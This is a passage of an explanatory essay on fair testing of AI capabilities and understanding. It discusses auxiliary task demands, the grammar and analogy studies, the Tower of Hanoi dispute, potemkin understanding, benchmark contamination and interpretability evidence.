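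One of Firestone's examples concerns image classifiers that confidently labelled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The classifiers had to choose from a fixed list of labels, so they could not answer "black and white bars". When Firestone and a colleague had people label the same patterns from the same kind of list, people agreed with the classifiers more often than chance would predict. At least some of the strange answers therefore came partly from the limited list of labels.

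Fair testing can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with people who taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone compares him to nine image-classifying networks that researchers trained to judge whether two shapes were the same. The networks learned to tell whether shapes were touching, but did little or no better than chance at telling whether they matched. On one such matching problem, people needed six examples, while the best network made no real progress after a million. The pictures were simple, there were only two possible answers, and ducklings can do similar tasks. Firestone concluded that the difference was deep, but only for networks of that design.

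Claims about human performance need checking too. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics examine machines' scores sceptically but pay little attention to how they choose and score the human equivalent, and so may measure machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Researchers can test a critic's claim that any person would get a question right by giving the question to some people.

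### What it means for a model to try

Philosophers have often defined a person's abilities with a conditional: she can do something if she would succeed if she tried. Some have adapted this definition to AI, so that a model can do X if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever it "tries". The conditions include the wording of the prompt, the settings and how much the model may write before it answers. Success has to be reliable because a program that typed random words would occasionally answer a question correctly.

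Here, a model "tries" to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X, which doesn't require a will or an intention. Suppose a model answers 42 when someone asks for six times seven. If it is multiplying, its answer should change when the question changes to six times eight, and stay the same when the question becomes "multiply six by seven". A model that answers 42 to everything is not trying to multiply, so its one correct answer is no evidence that it can. A model that answers 41 to the original question and 47 to six times eight may be trying to multiply and getting it wrong.

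Under this definition, a refusal differs from a failure. Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making weapons. A model that refuses hasn't tried, so its refusal is not evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

But the definition is easy to abuse, because anyone who decides which answers were real attempts after marking them can dismiss every mistake as a case of not trying. Examiners need to choose their criterion for trying in advance and report how many answers it excluded. If a model made a real attempt at only five questions out of a hundred, getting all five right is weak evidence of a general ability. Testing also can't distinguish between two procedures that give the same answer to every question, a possibility Block raised with his lookup machine.

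*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) makes a related distinction between latent and absent abilities. Researchers can bring out a latent ability by changing the prompt or by steering (adjusting the network's internal activity), but a model can acquire an absent ability only through more training. In Alexander's retests, placing the keys looks like a latent ability, but the older model may have lacked the ability to count the cookies.

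### Asking about grammar

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of auxiliary factor that affect language models: extra task demands, limits on computation, and interference between mechanisms inside the network.

Their example of an extra demand comes from *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024). Hu and Frank tested in two ways whether a model could tell which sentence in a pair was grammatical, using pairs such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs".

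One way was to show the model both sentences and ask it to pick the grammatical one by replying with 1 or 2. Hu and Frank asked twice, swapping the order of the sentences, so that a model that tended to answer 1 would gain no advantage. The other way was to compare the probabilities the model gave the two sentences. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and multiplying the probabilities of the words in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. These two sentences are identical until the last word, so if a model gives "chair" a probability of 2% and "chairs" 0.01%, it rates the grammatical sentence as 200 times as likely. This method doesn't require the model to interpret a question or match a sentence to a number.

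Hu and Frank tested 13 openly available models. The largest had about 70 times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the smallest. Reading a model's probabilities generally gave better results than asking it, and the difference was generally greater for smaller models. In two model families, asking gave results close to chance at every size tested.

When a larger model passes a test that a smaller one failed, it may have gained the ability, or it may only have become better at handling the question, so a closed gap may not reflect a new ability. Hu and Frank saw something similar within a single model when they tested ten versions saved during its training. The probabilities it assigned to words showed that it could predict the last word of a passage much earlier in training than it gave that word in reply to a question.

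Making a test less demanding doesn't always help, though. Hu and Frank also used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting price for the coat is $3, but the right one is $1.50, which makes the chair $11.50. Even when the researchers only compared the probabilities of these two kinds of answer, the larger models gave the tempting kind a much higher probability. The demands of writing out an answer can't explain that failure.

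Whether a demand is auxiliary also depends on which ability is in dispute. Millière and Rathkopf treat answering questions about grammar as separate from keeping track of grammar. That seems right, since young children speak grammatically long before they can judge whether a sentence is grammatical. But on Hills's account, understanding why a sentence is wrong includes being able to explain why. A model that passes only when researchers read the probabilities it assigns to sentences has shown that it can distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but it hasn't shown that it understands grammar in her sense.

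### Nested sentences

In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2 on sentences like "The keys that the man holds are red", where one clause sits inside another and each verb has to agree with its own noun. They used the models' probabilities instead of asking them questions, so the demands of answering a question can't explain the result. The models made almost no mistakes on the inner verb, "holds".

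Lakretz and his team then added three words, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red". With a singular man between plural keys and plural cabinets, the models preferred "hold" to "holds" more often than not. They did better on this inner verb with other combinations of singular and plural, and they scored above chance on the outer verb, "are". People also find the inner verb harder than the outer one, but in an earlier experiment they scored above chance on it. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the models fell short in processing recursive structure, in which phrases are put inside other phrases. Many linguists consider the ability to do this central to human language.

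The people and the models took different tests. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that the people received substantial training, with examples, instructions and feedback, while the models received only the beginning of a sentence. Nothing in that prompt indicates that the continuation should be grammatically correct, and people often write "hold" in such places. A model that predicts ordinary text may therefore be predicting a common human mistake.

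Lappin (2026) reports in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* that the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen reran the comparison with two versions of a model called Chinchilla, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. Lampinen put two example sentences in the prompt, which gave the models less information than the people had received. The smaller model did at least as well as people, and the larger one beat them on almost every kind of nested sentence. With eight examples, both models improved significantly.

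Two examples could hardly have taught a model English grammar, so they probably showed it what kind of task it was facing. Missing instructions are therefore a good explanation of the earlier failure. Lampinen used different and larger models, so this explanation isn't proven for GPT-2, which might have failed even with the same two examples. But his result does refute the general claim that models of this type can't process such sentences as well as people do.

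The result also suggests a different explanation for people's failures. Lappin describes an argument that models beat people at most linguistic tasks because models have perfect access to all the text before them, while people have limited memory. If so, a test meant to examine a special human competence partly measures memory, and scoring below Chinchilla doesn't show that a person is ignorant of grammar.

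### Room to compute, and interference

Some problems are hard to answer immediately because each step depends on the one before. Suppose a ball is under the left of three cups. Someone swaps the left and middle cups, then the middle and right, then the left and right. The ball moves to the middle, then the right, then back to the left. A person who writes down the ball's position after each swap can follow any number of swaps.

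A language model that has to answer at once passes the question through a fixed number of layers. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work which found that models built this way can't solve many step-by-step problems in one pass. If the model writes out its reasoning, it makes another pass for every word or piece of a word and can use what it has already written. It may then solve a problem it fails when it has to answer at once.

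They also describe an experimental model that can repeat part of its internal computation before it answers, without writing any text. It had to fill the blank in a sentence about making lamps from glow sticks in jars, where the writer had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big. The sentence resembles Levesque's trophy and suitcase example. With the question and the model unchanged, the model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more.

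People accept that someone can multiply if she can work out 47 times 86 on paper but not in her head. But someone who needs an hour with a dictionary for each reply can't hold a conversation in French, though she can translate it. Limits on computation are therefore auxiliary only when speed is not part of the ability in dispute.

With interference, a network has a sound method, but something else in it spoils the result. Millière and Rathkopf cite small networks that learned clock arithmetic, where nine plus five makes two. The networks had already developed a general method while answers they had memorized earlier were still causing mistakes on new sums. This excuse is harder for outsiders to check than the others, because rewording a question or allowing more time may not remove the interference, so researchers have to look for it inside the network.

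### Letter strings in a scrambled alphabet

A dispute about analogies shows how hard it can be to decide what a test measures. In 2023 Taylor Webb and his colleagues reported that language models matched or beat the average person on several kinds of new analogy problem. In one kind, A B C changes to A B E, and the question is what M N O should change to. The last letter moves two places forward in the alphabet, so the answer is M N Q.

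Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that success might depend on familiarity with the alphabet. In 2024 they gave models similar problems with the letters in a new order. Suppose the new alphabet begins

T G R M B K X D

and T G R changes to T G B. The last letter has again moved two places, from R past M to B. To change M B K in the same way, one has to move K two places, past X to D, so the answer is M B D. As Millière and Rathkopf relate, the models did worse on problems of this kind, and Lewis and Mitchell took the drop as evidence that they lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

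This challenge was well designed because it used a counterfactual case to test understanding. Someone who understands the original problem grasps a relation between letters and can apply it to an alphabet in a different order. A model that had merely absorbed thousands of puzzles about the ordinary alphabet would have trouble.

Webb's team replied that the scrambled problems also require counting. A model has to work out where each letter comes in the new order, and language models of the time counted unreliably unless they could run a program to do it. People have to keep track of the steps too, but they can look back at the printed alphabet, so counting may be easier for them. The team also presented evidence that GPT-4 could solve scrambled problems when it could write and run code.

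Counting seems to be a separate ability from analogy. Someone who sees that the last letter should move two places, but then miscounts, has understood the puzzle. So the code result supports Webb's explanation if the model worked out the rule and used the code only to apply it. It doesn't show that the model could do the whole task unaided, which matters if the claim is that it matches people who had no such tool.

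Wrong answers could help settle the matter. In the example above, M B X would suggest that a model had found the rule but moved one place too few. M B M would suggest that it had gone back to the ordinary alphabet, as Lewis and Mitchell's explanation would predict, because M comes two places after K there. Scoring both answers simply as wrong discards this evidence.

### The "Illusion of Thinking"

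In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The researchers used puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In another puzzle, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom.

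The models solved small versions, but their accuracy fell to zero as the puzzles grew. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for the Tower of Hanoi made little difference. The researchers concluded that the models' reasoning broke down beyond a certain complexity.

Critics soon pointed out that the river puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three have no solution, but the study had counted the models' answers to them as failures. Critics also argued that the models ran out of space in the Tower of Hanoi because the study required a full list of moves. A stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the list. The table assumes that a model uses ten tokens per move and gets each move right 99.9% of the time.

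| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Almost zero |

Models that could write about 64,000 tokens could not have listed all the moves for fifteen disks. But they already failed at around eight to ten disks, where the list would have fitted easily. Small slips better explain those failures, since a single wrong move spoils the whole answer. A person who knew the method perfectly might also slip somewhere in a thousand moves.

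Some critics asked models to write a program that prints the moves for the Tower of Hanoi, and the programs worked. This tests whether a model can state the method without requiring it to produce a long, faultless list of moves. A sceptic can fairly reply that the puzzle is a standard programming exercise, so the models had probably seen the program many times.

Later that summer, researchers in Spain reran both puzzles. When they used only river crossings that had solutions, a model solved some with more than a hundred pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still failed at about eight disks, even when allowed to work through the puzzle in stages. The critics' objections therefore accounted for the river-crossing failures but only some of the Hanoi failures. The tests used models from 2025. The strongest systems now complete software projects that require far longer chains of dependent steps,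 so the eight-disk limit is a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Telling an obstacle from an excuse

The objection is that someone can excuse any failure by saying that the wording was odd, the model had too little time, or another mechanism interfered. Similar excuses could be used to defend the claim that a pocket calculator understands French but hasn't yet had the right buttons pressed, which nobody would accept.

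Millière and Rathkopf's treatment of the grammar experiment suggests how to rule out such excuses. A demand is genuine if it makes performance worse, and auxiliary if meeting it is not part of the ability in dispute. Researchers can test whether a demand is genuine by removing it and seeing whether performance recovers. Whether it is auxiliary depends on what the ability is, so the two sides should agree on that before the test. The excuse for the calculator fails because the calculator produces no French under any conditions.

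The help also must not do the task for the model. If a prompt contains the answers, passing the test doesn't show that the model has the ability. Researchers can check for this by giving the same help to a system that clearly lacks the ability. If that system also starts to pass, the help makes it possible to pass without the ability.

*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) turns the idea into three scores: how well a model does a task unaided, how well it does when given correct answers to the steps the task depends on, and how well it does when given false ones. In the scrambled alphabet, researchers could print each letter's position beside it. Suppose a model solves 30% of the problems unaided. If correct positions raised this to 85%, counting would have been the main obstacle. If they raised it only to 35%, the model would probably have trouble with the analogy itself. False positions show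 whether the model uses the numbers at all, because they should lower its score if it does.

The memory limit in ARC-AGI-3 is a good excuse for a low score. Keeping a record of one's own reasoning is not part of working out a game's rules, and GPT-6 Astra scored much higher when it could keep one. Too little search would be a weaker excuse for KataGo's losses, because it still lost most of its games with much more search.

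If a prompt was ambiguous, as Alexander's question about the keys may have been, people should have trouble with it too. But if people find two wordings equally clear and a model regularly passes with one and fails with the other, that sensitivity is evidence against understanding, because understanding includes coping with new versions of a problem. *The Master Key Hypothesis* accordingly counts an ability as present only if performance survives small changes in the question and the prompt. Anyone who has to find a special wording for each question to show that a model understands has conceded most of the disputed claim.

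### How much failure is enough

A claim that a model can do something means that it will do it under some suitable conditions, such as the right prompt. One success proves the claim, but no number of failures strictly disproves it, because there are too many possible prompts to test them all.

A single success proves an ability only if luck and leaked answers can't explain it. A correct answer to a yes-or-no question proves almost nothing, since guessing would get it right half the time. A correct proof of a previously unproved theorem does show ability, because nobody finds one by luck and there was no answer to leak. For most abilities, we need to find conditions in which the model succeeds on many varied questions. Even then, the model may be using a shortcut that works only on questions of that kind.

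One failed question is similarly weak evidence. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls an isolated failure "an observation rather than a diagnosis", because the model may have produced an unlucky answer, the question may have been ambiguous, or the marking software may have misread the reply. The paper looks instead for consistent failure across groups of similar questions.

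Repeated failure is strong evidence when the failures have no likely cause in common except a missing ability. In the earlier example of an unfair test, one failure lowered the chance that a system had the ability from 50% to only 44%. Five failures on such tests, each unfair for an unrelated reason, would lower it to about 22%. If all five tests had the same unclear instruction, the chance would stay close to 44%. A critic therefore gets stronger evidence by varying the format, wording and subject than by collecting fifty more examples of the same kind.

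A failed test is also better evidence of a missing ability if the critic has already removed the most plausible obstacles, and if people or animals succeed under the same conditions. The sceptic's best cases in Firestone's review have both features. Nim was taught a language he could physically produce, and the networks that couldn't tell same from different were given simple pictures and a million examples. Firestone accepts that a gentler test could conceivably have revealed the ability in either case, but thinks that too few other explanations remain to justify holding back a conclusion. Someone who still believes in the ability should be able to name the obstacle and say how to remove it.

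Other researchers can try to remove an obstacle only if they know the conditions of the original test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) lists details that an evaluation should specify, including the exact version of the system, its settings, the tools it could use and how much it was allowed to write. These details also limit what can be concluded from a failure. A model that fails at a low reasoning setting and without tools may lack the ability to do the task quickly and unaided, but that is no reason to conclude that it couldn't do the task with an hour to work and a computer to use.

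## When a passed test hides a missing ability

Teachers can test understanding with short exams because people tend to misunderstand a subject in only a few ways. If the questions catch each of the usual mistakes, a student who answers them all correctly probably understands the subject. A machine might misunderstand the subject in ways that no student does, so it could pass the same exam without understanding it.

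Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, state this argument formally. They treat a concept as a rule that sorts examples into valid and invalid ones. Let X be the set of all texts relevant to the concept. For the concept of a haiku, X would include poems and proposed definitions. The argument then needs four terms:

- An interpretation is a function f that assigns 1 to each text in X that it counts as valid and 0 to every other text. The correct interpretation is f∗.
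- F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold, and F_l is the set that language models might have.
- A keystone is a set S of texts from X such that, if f is in F_h and f(x) = f∗(x) for every x in S, then f = f∗. It must also be minimal, so that it would stop working if anyone removed a text from it. In words, no person who misunderstands the concept would get every question in S right.
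- A potemkin is a text x for which f(x) ≠ f∗(x), where f belongs to a model that has answered every question in S correctly.

The name comes from the fake village fronts that the Russian minister Grigory Potemkin reputedly put up to impress Catherine the Great.

Suppose everyone holds one of three views about haiku. Some think a haiku has three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, which we can take as correct. Others think the pattern is 5-8-5, and the rest think any three lines will do. The last row of the table adds a fourth view that no person holds but a machine might.

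| Interpretation | 5-7-5 poem | 5-8-5 poem | 4-4-4 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables | Haiku | Not a haiku | Not a haiku |
| Lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables | Not a haiku | Haiku | Not a haiku |
| Any three lines | Haiku | Haiku | Haiku |
| Machine: three lines, none over seven syllables | Haiku | Not a haiku | Haiku |

Among people, only those who understand what a haiku is will say that a poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables is not one. This single question is therefore enough to test a person's understanding of the concept, which makes it a keystone. The machine also rejects that poem, but it then accepts a poem with lines of 4, 4 and 4 syllables as a haiku. An error like this, made after passing a test that would show understanding in a person, is called a potemkin.

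An examiner could catch this machine by adding the 4-4-4 poem to the exam, but another machine might go wrong only on poems about trains. Even with 20 poems to classify, there are 2^20, or about a million, possible interpretations. Ten correct answers leave 2^10, or 1,024, of them, and only one of those is right. Examiners can ignore most of the others when testing people because they are absurd and nobody thinks that way. A human keystone is a valid test for models only if models have no misunderstandings that people lack, which researchers have to find out by experiment.

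### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and her team used definitions as their test of understanding, assuming that a person who can clearly define a concept understands it. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a definition was correct, they tested whether the model could use the concept.

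In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when it had to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When asked whether those two words rhyme, it correctly said that they do not.

| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying: is this an example of the concept? | 0.55 | 27.5% |
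| Generating: write an example that meets certain conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing: change a text so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The two columns differ in the first row because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for classification, so that 1 would mean no better than chance. Classification questions have two possible answers, so a model that guessed would get half of them wrong. The researchers did not double the other two rates because a random string of words would almost never be a correct answer.

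The researchers also ran two automated tests of whether models answer consistently, this time on nine models. In the first, a model wrote examples and non-examples of each concept. The researchers then showed the model each one in a new conversation and asked whether it was an example. The average score, doubled as before, was 0.22, which means the models contradicted their earlier answers 11% of the time. GPT-4o did so 32% of the time, and the reasoning model o3-mini less than 2%.

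The second test began with questions from a standard benchmark. When a model answered one correctly, it had to write five related questions and answer them. It later marked those answers, along with versions in which it had deliberately planted a subtle error. The average score was 0.62, which means the models' marks differed from the expected ones 31% of the time. In one case, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, then marked that answer wrong.

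The researchers call this second figure a lower bound on the true rate. When a model marks its own answer wrong, either the answer or the marking is mistaken, and the test misses cases where the model marks a wrong answer as correct. But a mistake is not always a misunderstanding. Someone who miscounts the generations in a family tree, and notices on rereading, still understands what a third cousin is. The figure is therefore a lower bound on mistakes in general, many of which may be slips.

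### Objections to the potemkin experiment

An online critique, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, disputes the assumption that people who can define a concept understand it. Students memorize definitions to pass exams without understanding them, and many people can give good examples of a concept they couldn't define. If so, a definition is not a keystone, and the models' errors are not potemkins in the formal sense. The critique also notes that nobody gave the tasks to people for comparison.

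Mancoridis and her colleagues had anticipated part of this. In a further analysis, they required models to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept correctly. Models that met this stricter standard did only modestly better on further questions. They also judged that people who understood the concepts would not make mistakes like the models', but they based this on inspecting examples and did not test anyone.

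Some of the tasks would be hard for people. One game theory prompt asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes where no player can gain without another losing). Two of the models failed every generation prompt in game theory, but a person who could define Pareto optimality might also need several attempts at that table. Arithmetic may therefore be an auxiliary factor in these failures, but it can't explain the failure on the poem, because finding a word that rhymes with "out" is easy.

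The marking is also open to question. The researchers themselves judged the definitions and much of the work on literary techniques. For psychological biases, they collected posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and hired psychologists to vote on which biases the writers showed. An answer that differed from the majority's may reflect a difference of opinion rather than a mistake. But computer programs marked the models' answers in game theory, where errors in generation were most common, so lenient or biased human marking can't explain the whole result.

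The missing human comparison matters more for the claim that these errors are unlike any a person would make than for whether the models understood. On Hills's account, understanding includes drawing conclusions in new cases as well as giving explanations, so a model that can only define a concept, like a student who has only memorized the definition, has at most part of what understanding requires.

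Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, accept the finding about the poem but reject the name "Potemkin". A Potemkin village has nothing behind its front, whereas GPT-4o could explain the rhyme scheme and spot the failed rhyme. In people, the abilities to explain, apply and check usually come together, so a teacher can test one and infer the others. Queloz and Beckmann argue that separate mechanisms may support these abilities in a language model. They call such understanding polyphonic, echoing the philosopher Mikhail Bakhtin's account of the many independent voices in Dostoevsky's novels.

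This is a good reason not to call the models' correct explanations an illusion. But it also supports the main practical point of the potemkin experiment, that a correct explanation from a model is weak evidence that the model can do what it has explained.

### Newer models

The models in the potemkin experiment date from 2024 and early 2025. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) adapted the method to ARC puzzles and tested five newer models. ARC normally tests only whether a solver can apply a puzzle's rule to a new grid. PotARCin adds five tasks that use the same rule: writing a program that carries it out, judging whether each of five pairs of grids follows it, inventing a new pair, repairing a broken pair, and working backward from an output to a possible input.

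On 400 public puzzles, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved between 84% and 89% in the ordinary way. The best of them, Gemini, succeeded at all five other uses on only about 58%. The ordinary scores also predicted the new ones poorly. Kimi K2.5 solved the fewest puzzles in the ordinary way, 63%, but managed all five other uses about as often as Claude Opus 4.6, which had solved 88%.

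Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a solver with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests would pass all five only 59% of the time. The models did better than multiplying their separate scores would predict, because they tended to pass or fail several uses of the same puzzle together.

The models' mistakes are more informative than their totals. A person who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will make the same mistake in every poem. If the models had a slightly wrong rule, their wrong answers should have followed it. Beger and her co-authors looked at cases where a model had written a correct program and then made a mistake in another task. Only 21% of those mistaken answers agreed with the model's own program. Wrong answers will rarely agree with a correct program, so the low figure is unsurprising, but it does rule out the explanation that the models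 were consistently following a slightly wrong rule. In most of these cases, the model had stated the rule correctly and still did not follow it.

The newer study shows that models that solve most of the ordinary puzzles were still worse at using a puzzle's rule in other ways than at solving the puzzle. We can't tell from its rates whether models have improved since the original experiment, because writing a program for a puzzle and defining a haiku are such different tasks. The models also ran mostly at low reasoning effort, and nobody measured how well people would do at the five uses.

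A similar gap appears when models reason about other people's knowledge. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares direct questions about what a character in a story knows with questions that require using that information, such as what the character will do next. On one benchmark, models scored 21 to 72 percentage points lower on the applied questions. Interventions closed part of the gap, so some of these failures were not fixed limits.

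### Right answers from unintended rules

A model can also reach a correct answer by a rule that nobody intended. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) investigated this by asking three models for both the answer and the rule they had used. The study used ConceptARC, a set of 480 fairly easy puzzles built around simple ideas such as inside and outside. The models received the puzzles as tables of numbers, with each number standing for a colour.

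OpenAI's o3 got 76% of the grids right when it could also run programs, slightly more than the 73% for people. The researchers then read the rules behind the correct answers. For o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 27% of these rules were wrong or relied on an unintended pattern, compared with 19% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 7% for people.

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to pick the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to list the colours that occurred least often, sort them by their code numbers and take the second smallest. This fitted the examples and gave the right answer. If a new row contains colours 2, 5 and 8, once each and in that order, both rules pick 5. If the order is 5, 2, 8, the middle colour is 2, but Claude's rule still picks 5. In the terms of the haiku example, Claude had an interpretation outside the human set, and the test question did not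 expose it.

The size of the difference is uncertain. People saw coloured pictures, so they had no code numbers to mislead them, and they might have used similar shortcuts if given tables of numbers. The researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. A stated rule may also differ from the process that produced the answer, although the models' answers matched their stated rules in more than 90% of the cases the team checked. An unintended rule that fits every example also isn't exactly a mistake, since solvers aren't told which rule the designer had in mind.

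The study found the opposite problem when the models worked from pictures. There, o3 got only 29% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles. Someone who looked only at the grids would have overestimated its grasp of the rules in one format and underestimated it in the other.

More test questions for each puzzle would expose many unintended rules. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote software that generates new puzzles of this kind and produced 1,600, each with ten test grids. They tested models with published weights. The highest average score was 63% of the grids, but every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

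That score is much less impressive, but still far better than luck would produce. A model with a 63% chance of solving each grid, whatever the puzzle, would get all ten right only about 1% of the time. So the best model had probably found a reliable rule for some puzzles and an unreliable one, or none, for many others. One grid per puzzle isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

### Familiar questions and altered ones

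Asking for a definition is also a weak test of whether a machine understands a concept. The definition of a haiku appears in many books and web pages, so a model's training data almost certainly included it, often in nearly the words an examiner would expect. Researchers use the term "contamination" for the presence of test material in training data, and it is worst for the questions that teachers find most convenient.

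One remedy is to test models on material that did not exist when they were trained. Mancoridis and her colleagues took some of their literary examples from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended. Beger, Yi and Mitchell made 50 new puzzles by hand, partly because some developers had reportedly trained their models on the public ones. On the new puzzles, the five models succeeded at all five uses between 1% and 8% of the time. But the researchers thought the new puzzles were somewhat harder than the old ones, so the lower scores could reflect difficulty as well as contamination.

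Another remedy is to alter familiar questions in ways that shouldn't matter. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned school mathematics problems into templates so they could change the names and numbers. They also added irrelevant details, such as the undersized kiwis in the problem that a reader later gave to Claude. GPT-4o's score fell from 95% to 63% when these details were added. Many people have cited this as evidence that language models match patterns instead of reasoning.

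In March 2026, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated the test on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh's team had not released the problems with irrelevant details, so the paper used 945 new ones produced by an AI model. At first, scores fell by nearly the same amount as in 2024. Another model, GPT-5.5, then checked whether each added detail really was irrelevant and approved only 117 of the problems. On those, the scores of all three models fell by at most two percentage points, which could have been chance.

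One approved detail was a worker's unpaid days off in a month the question wasn't about. One rejected detail was that some of a player's three-point baskets had later counted as two-pointers, which clearly could change the total. A sensible student may well assume that such a detail matters if a teacher mentions it. GPT-4o was among the models that did badly in the original study, so newer technology can't explain its recovery. Much of the original drop may therefore have come from ambiguous questions, which are an auxiliary factor.

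The rerun leaves some doubt because an AI model chose which problems to keep, and it may have kept those whose irrelevant details are easiest for AI models to recognize. A second model approved 36% of the problems instead of 12%, although the drop was again too small to distinguish from zero. One rejected problem mentioned last month's sale price, which most people would probably ignore. Giving the rejected problems to people would show which of them are really ambiguous. Until someone does, the original result is weak evidence against current models, and the rerun is good but incomplete evidence in their favour.

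### Tests a sceptic could set in advance

Examiners can infer from a few answers how a candidate would do on thousands of possible questions, either by knowing how the candidate might misunderstand, as teachers do with people, or by choosing questions at random from the whole range. Random choice requires no theory of how machines go wrong. A model that gets one question in twenty wrong has only about a 5% chance of answering 59 random questions correctly (0.95^59). So if a model answers all 59 correctly, its error rate on questions of that kind is probably below 5%.

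Programs that generate puzzles make this practical, because they can supply as many new questions as an examiner wants. But the conclusion holds only for the kinds of questions the program can generate, and random questions are a poor way to find rare faults. An examiner would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of meeting an error that affects one question in a thousand. The researchers who beat KataGo found its weakness with rings by training a program to look for weaknesses.

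Varying what the model has to do also helps expose failures. Beger, Yi and Mitchell retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had succeeded at all five uses. Trying each use once exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while trying a single use five times did so in 20.2%. Repetition also helped, as GPT-5.4 failed at least once on 15 of the 20 puzzles over ten further rounds with new examples.

A sceptic could build a good test from these parts. Suppose she invents a verse form, found in no training data, in which each line must have one syllable fewer than the line before and the last word must rhyme with the first. She shows the model a few examples and asks it to state the rule, sort new poems, write some, and repair faulty ones. Then she changes the rule so that each line must have one syllable more than the line before, and asks which of the earlier poems would still qualify. This last question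 tests the counterfactual part of understanding, and a memorized definition would not help the model answer it.

She would need to make several such forms, in case one was unusually easy or hard, and give them to people under the same conditions. She could use their scores to set a fair passing mark and find any ambiguous instructions. Before testing any model, she could publish the generating program, the passing mark and her prediction, but keep the questions secret.

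She would also have to say in advance what a pass would change. If she thinks that models only imitate understanding of the concepts they have read about, she should predict that they will do much worse than people on rules that are new to them. A model that did as well as people across all the tasks would be strong evidence against that view. She could still ask for tests in other subjects, since success with invented verse is little evidence of understanding in medicine or law, but she could no longer claim that every language model fails to understand new rules.

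## Evidence from inside the models

Two systems can give the same answers on a well-designed exam but reach them in different ways. One program might have stored the fact that 36 plus 59 is 95, while another calculates it. Someone who can look inside both can tell them apart without waiting for either to make a mistake. This evidence doesn't depend on which tasks machines fail at a given time, so it would still be useful even if they stopped failing altogether.

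Language models are in one respect easier to examine than brains, because researchers can record every number a network computes, change some of them and run it again. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out from these numbers how a network produces its answers. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) organize the field's findings around an idea from epistemology, that understanding something means grasping connections.

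"Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models" divides understanding into three tiers. A model has conceptual understanding when it connects the different forms in which one thing can appear. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it connects different things in ways that match the facts, and it may also track changes in those facts. It has principled understanding when it uses one rule to cover many facts instead of memorizing each one.

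### Concepts: the Golden Gate Bridge

A text can name the Golden Gate Bridge, describe it as an orange bridge in San Francisco, or refer to it in another language. In Beckmann and Queloz's sense, a model has a concept of the bridge if all these references activate the same feature, a pattern of activity that stands for the bridge.

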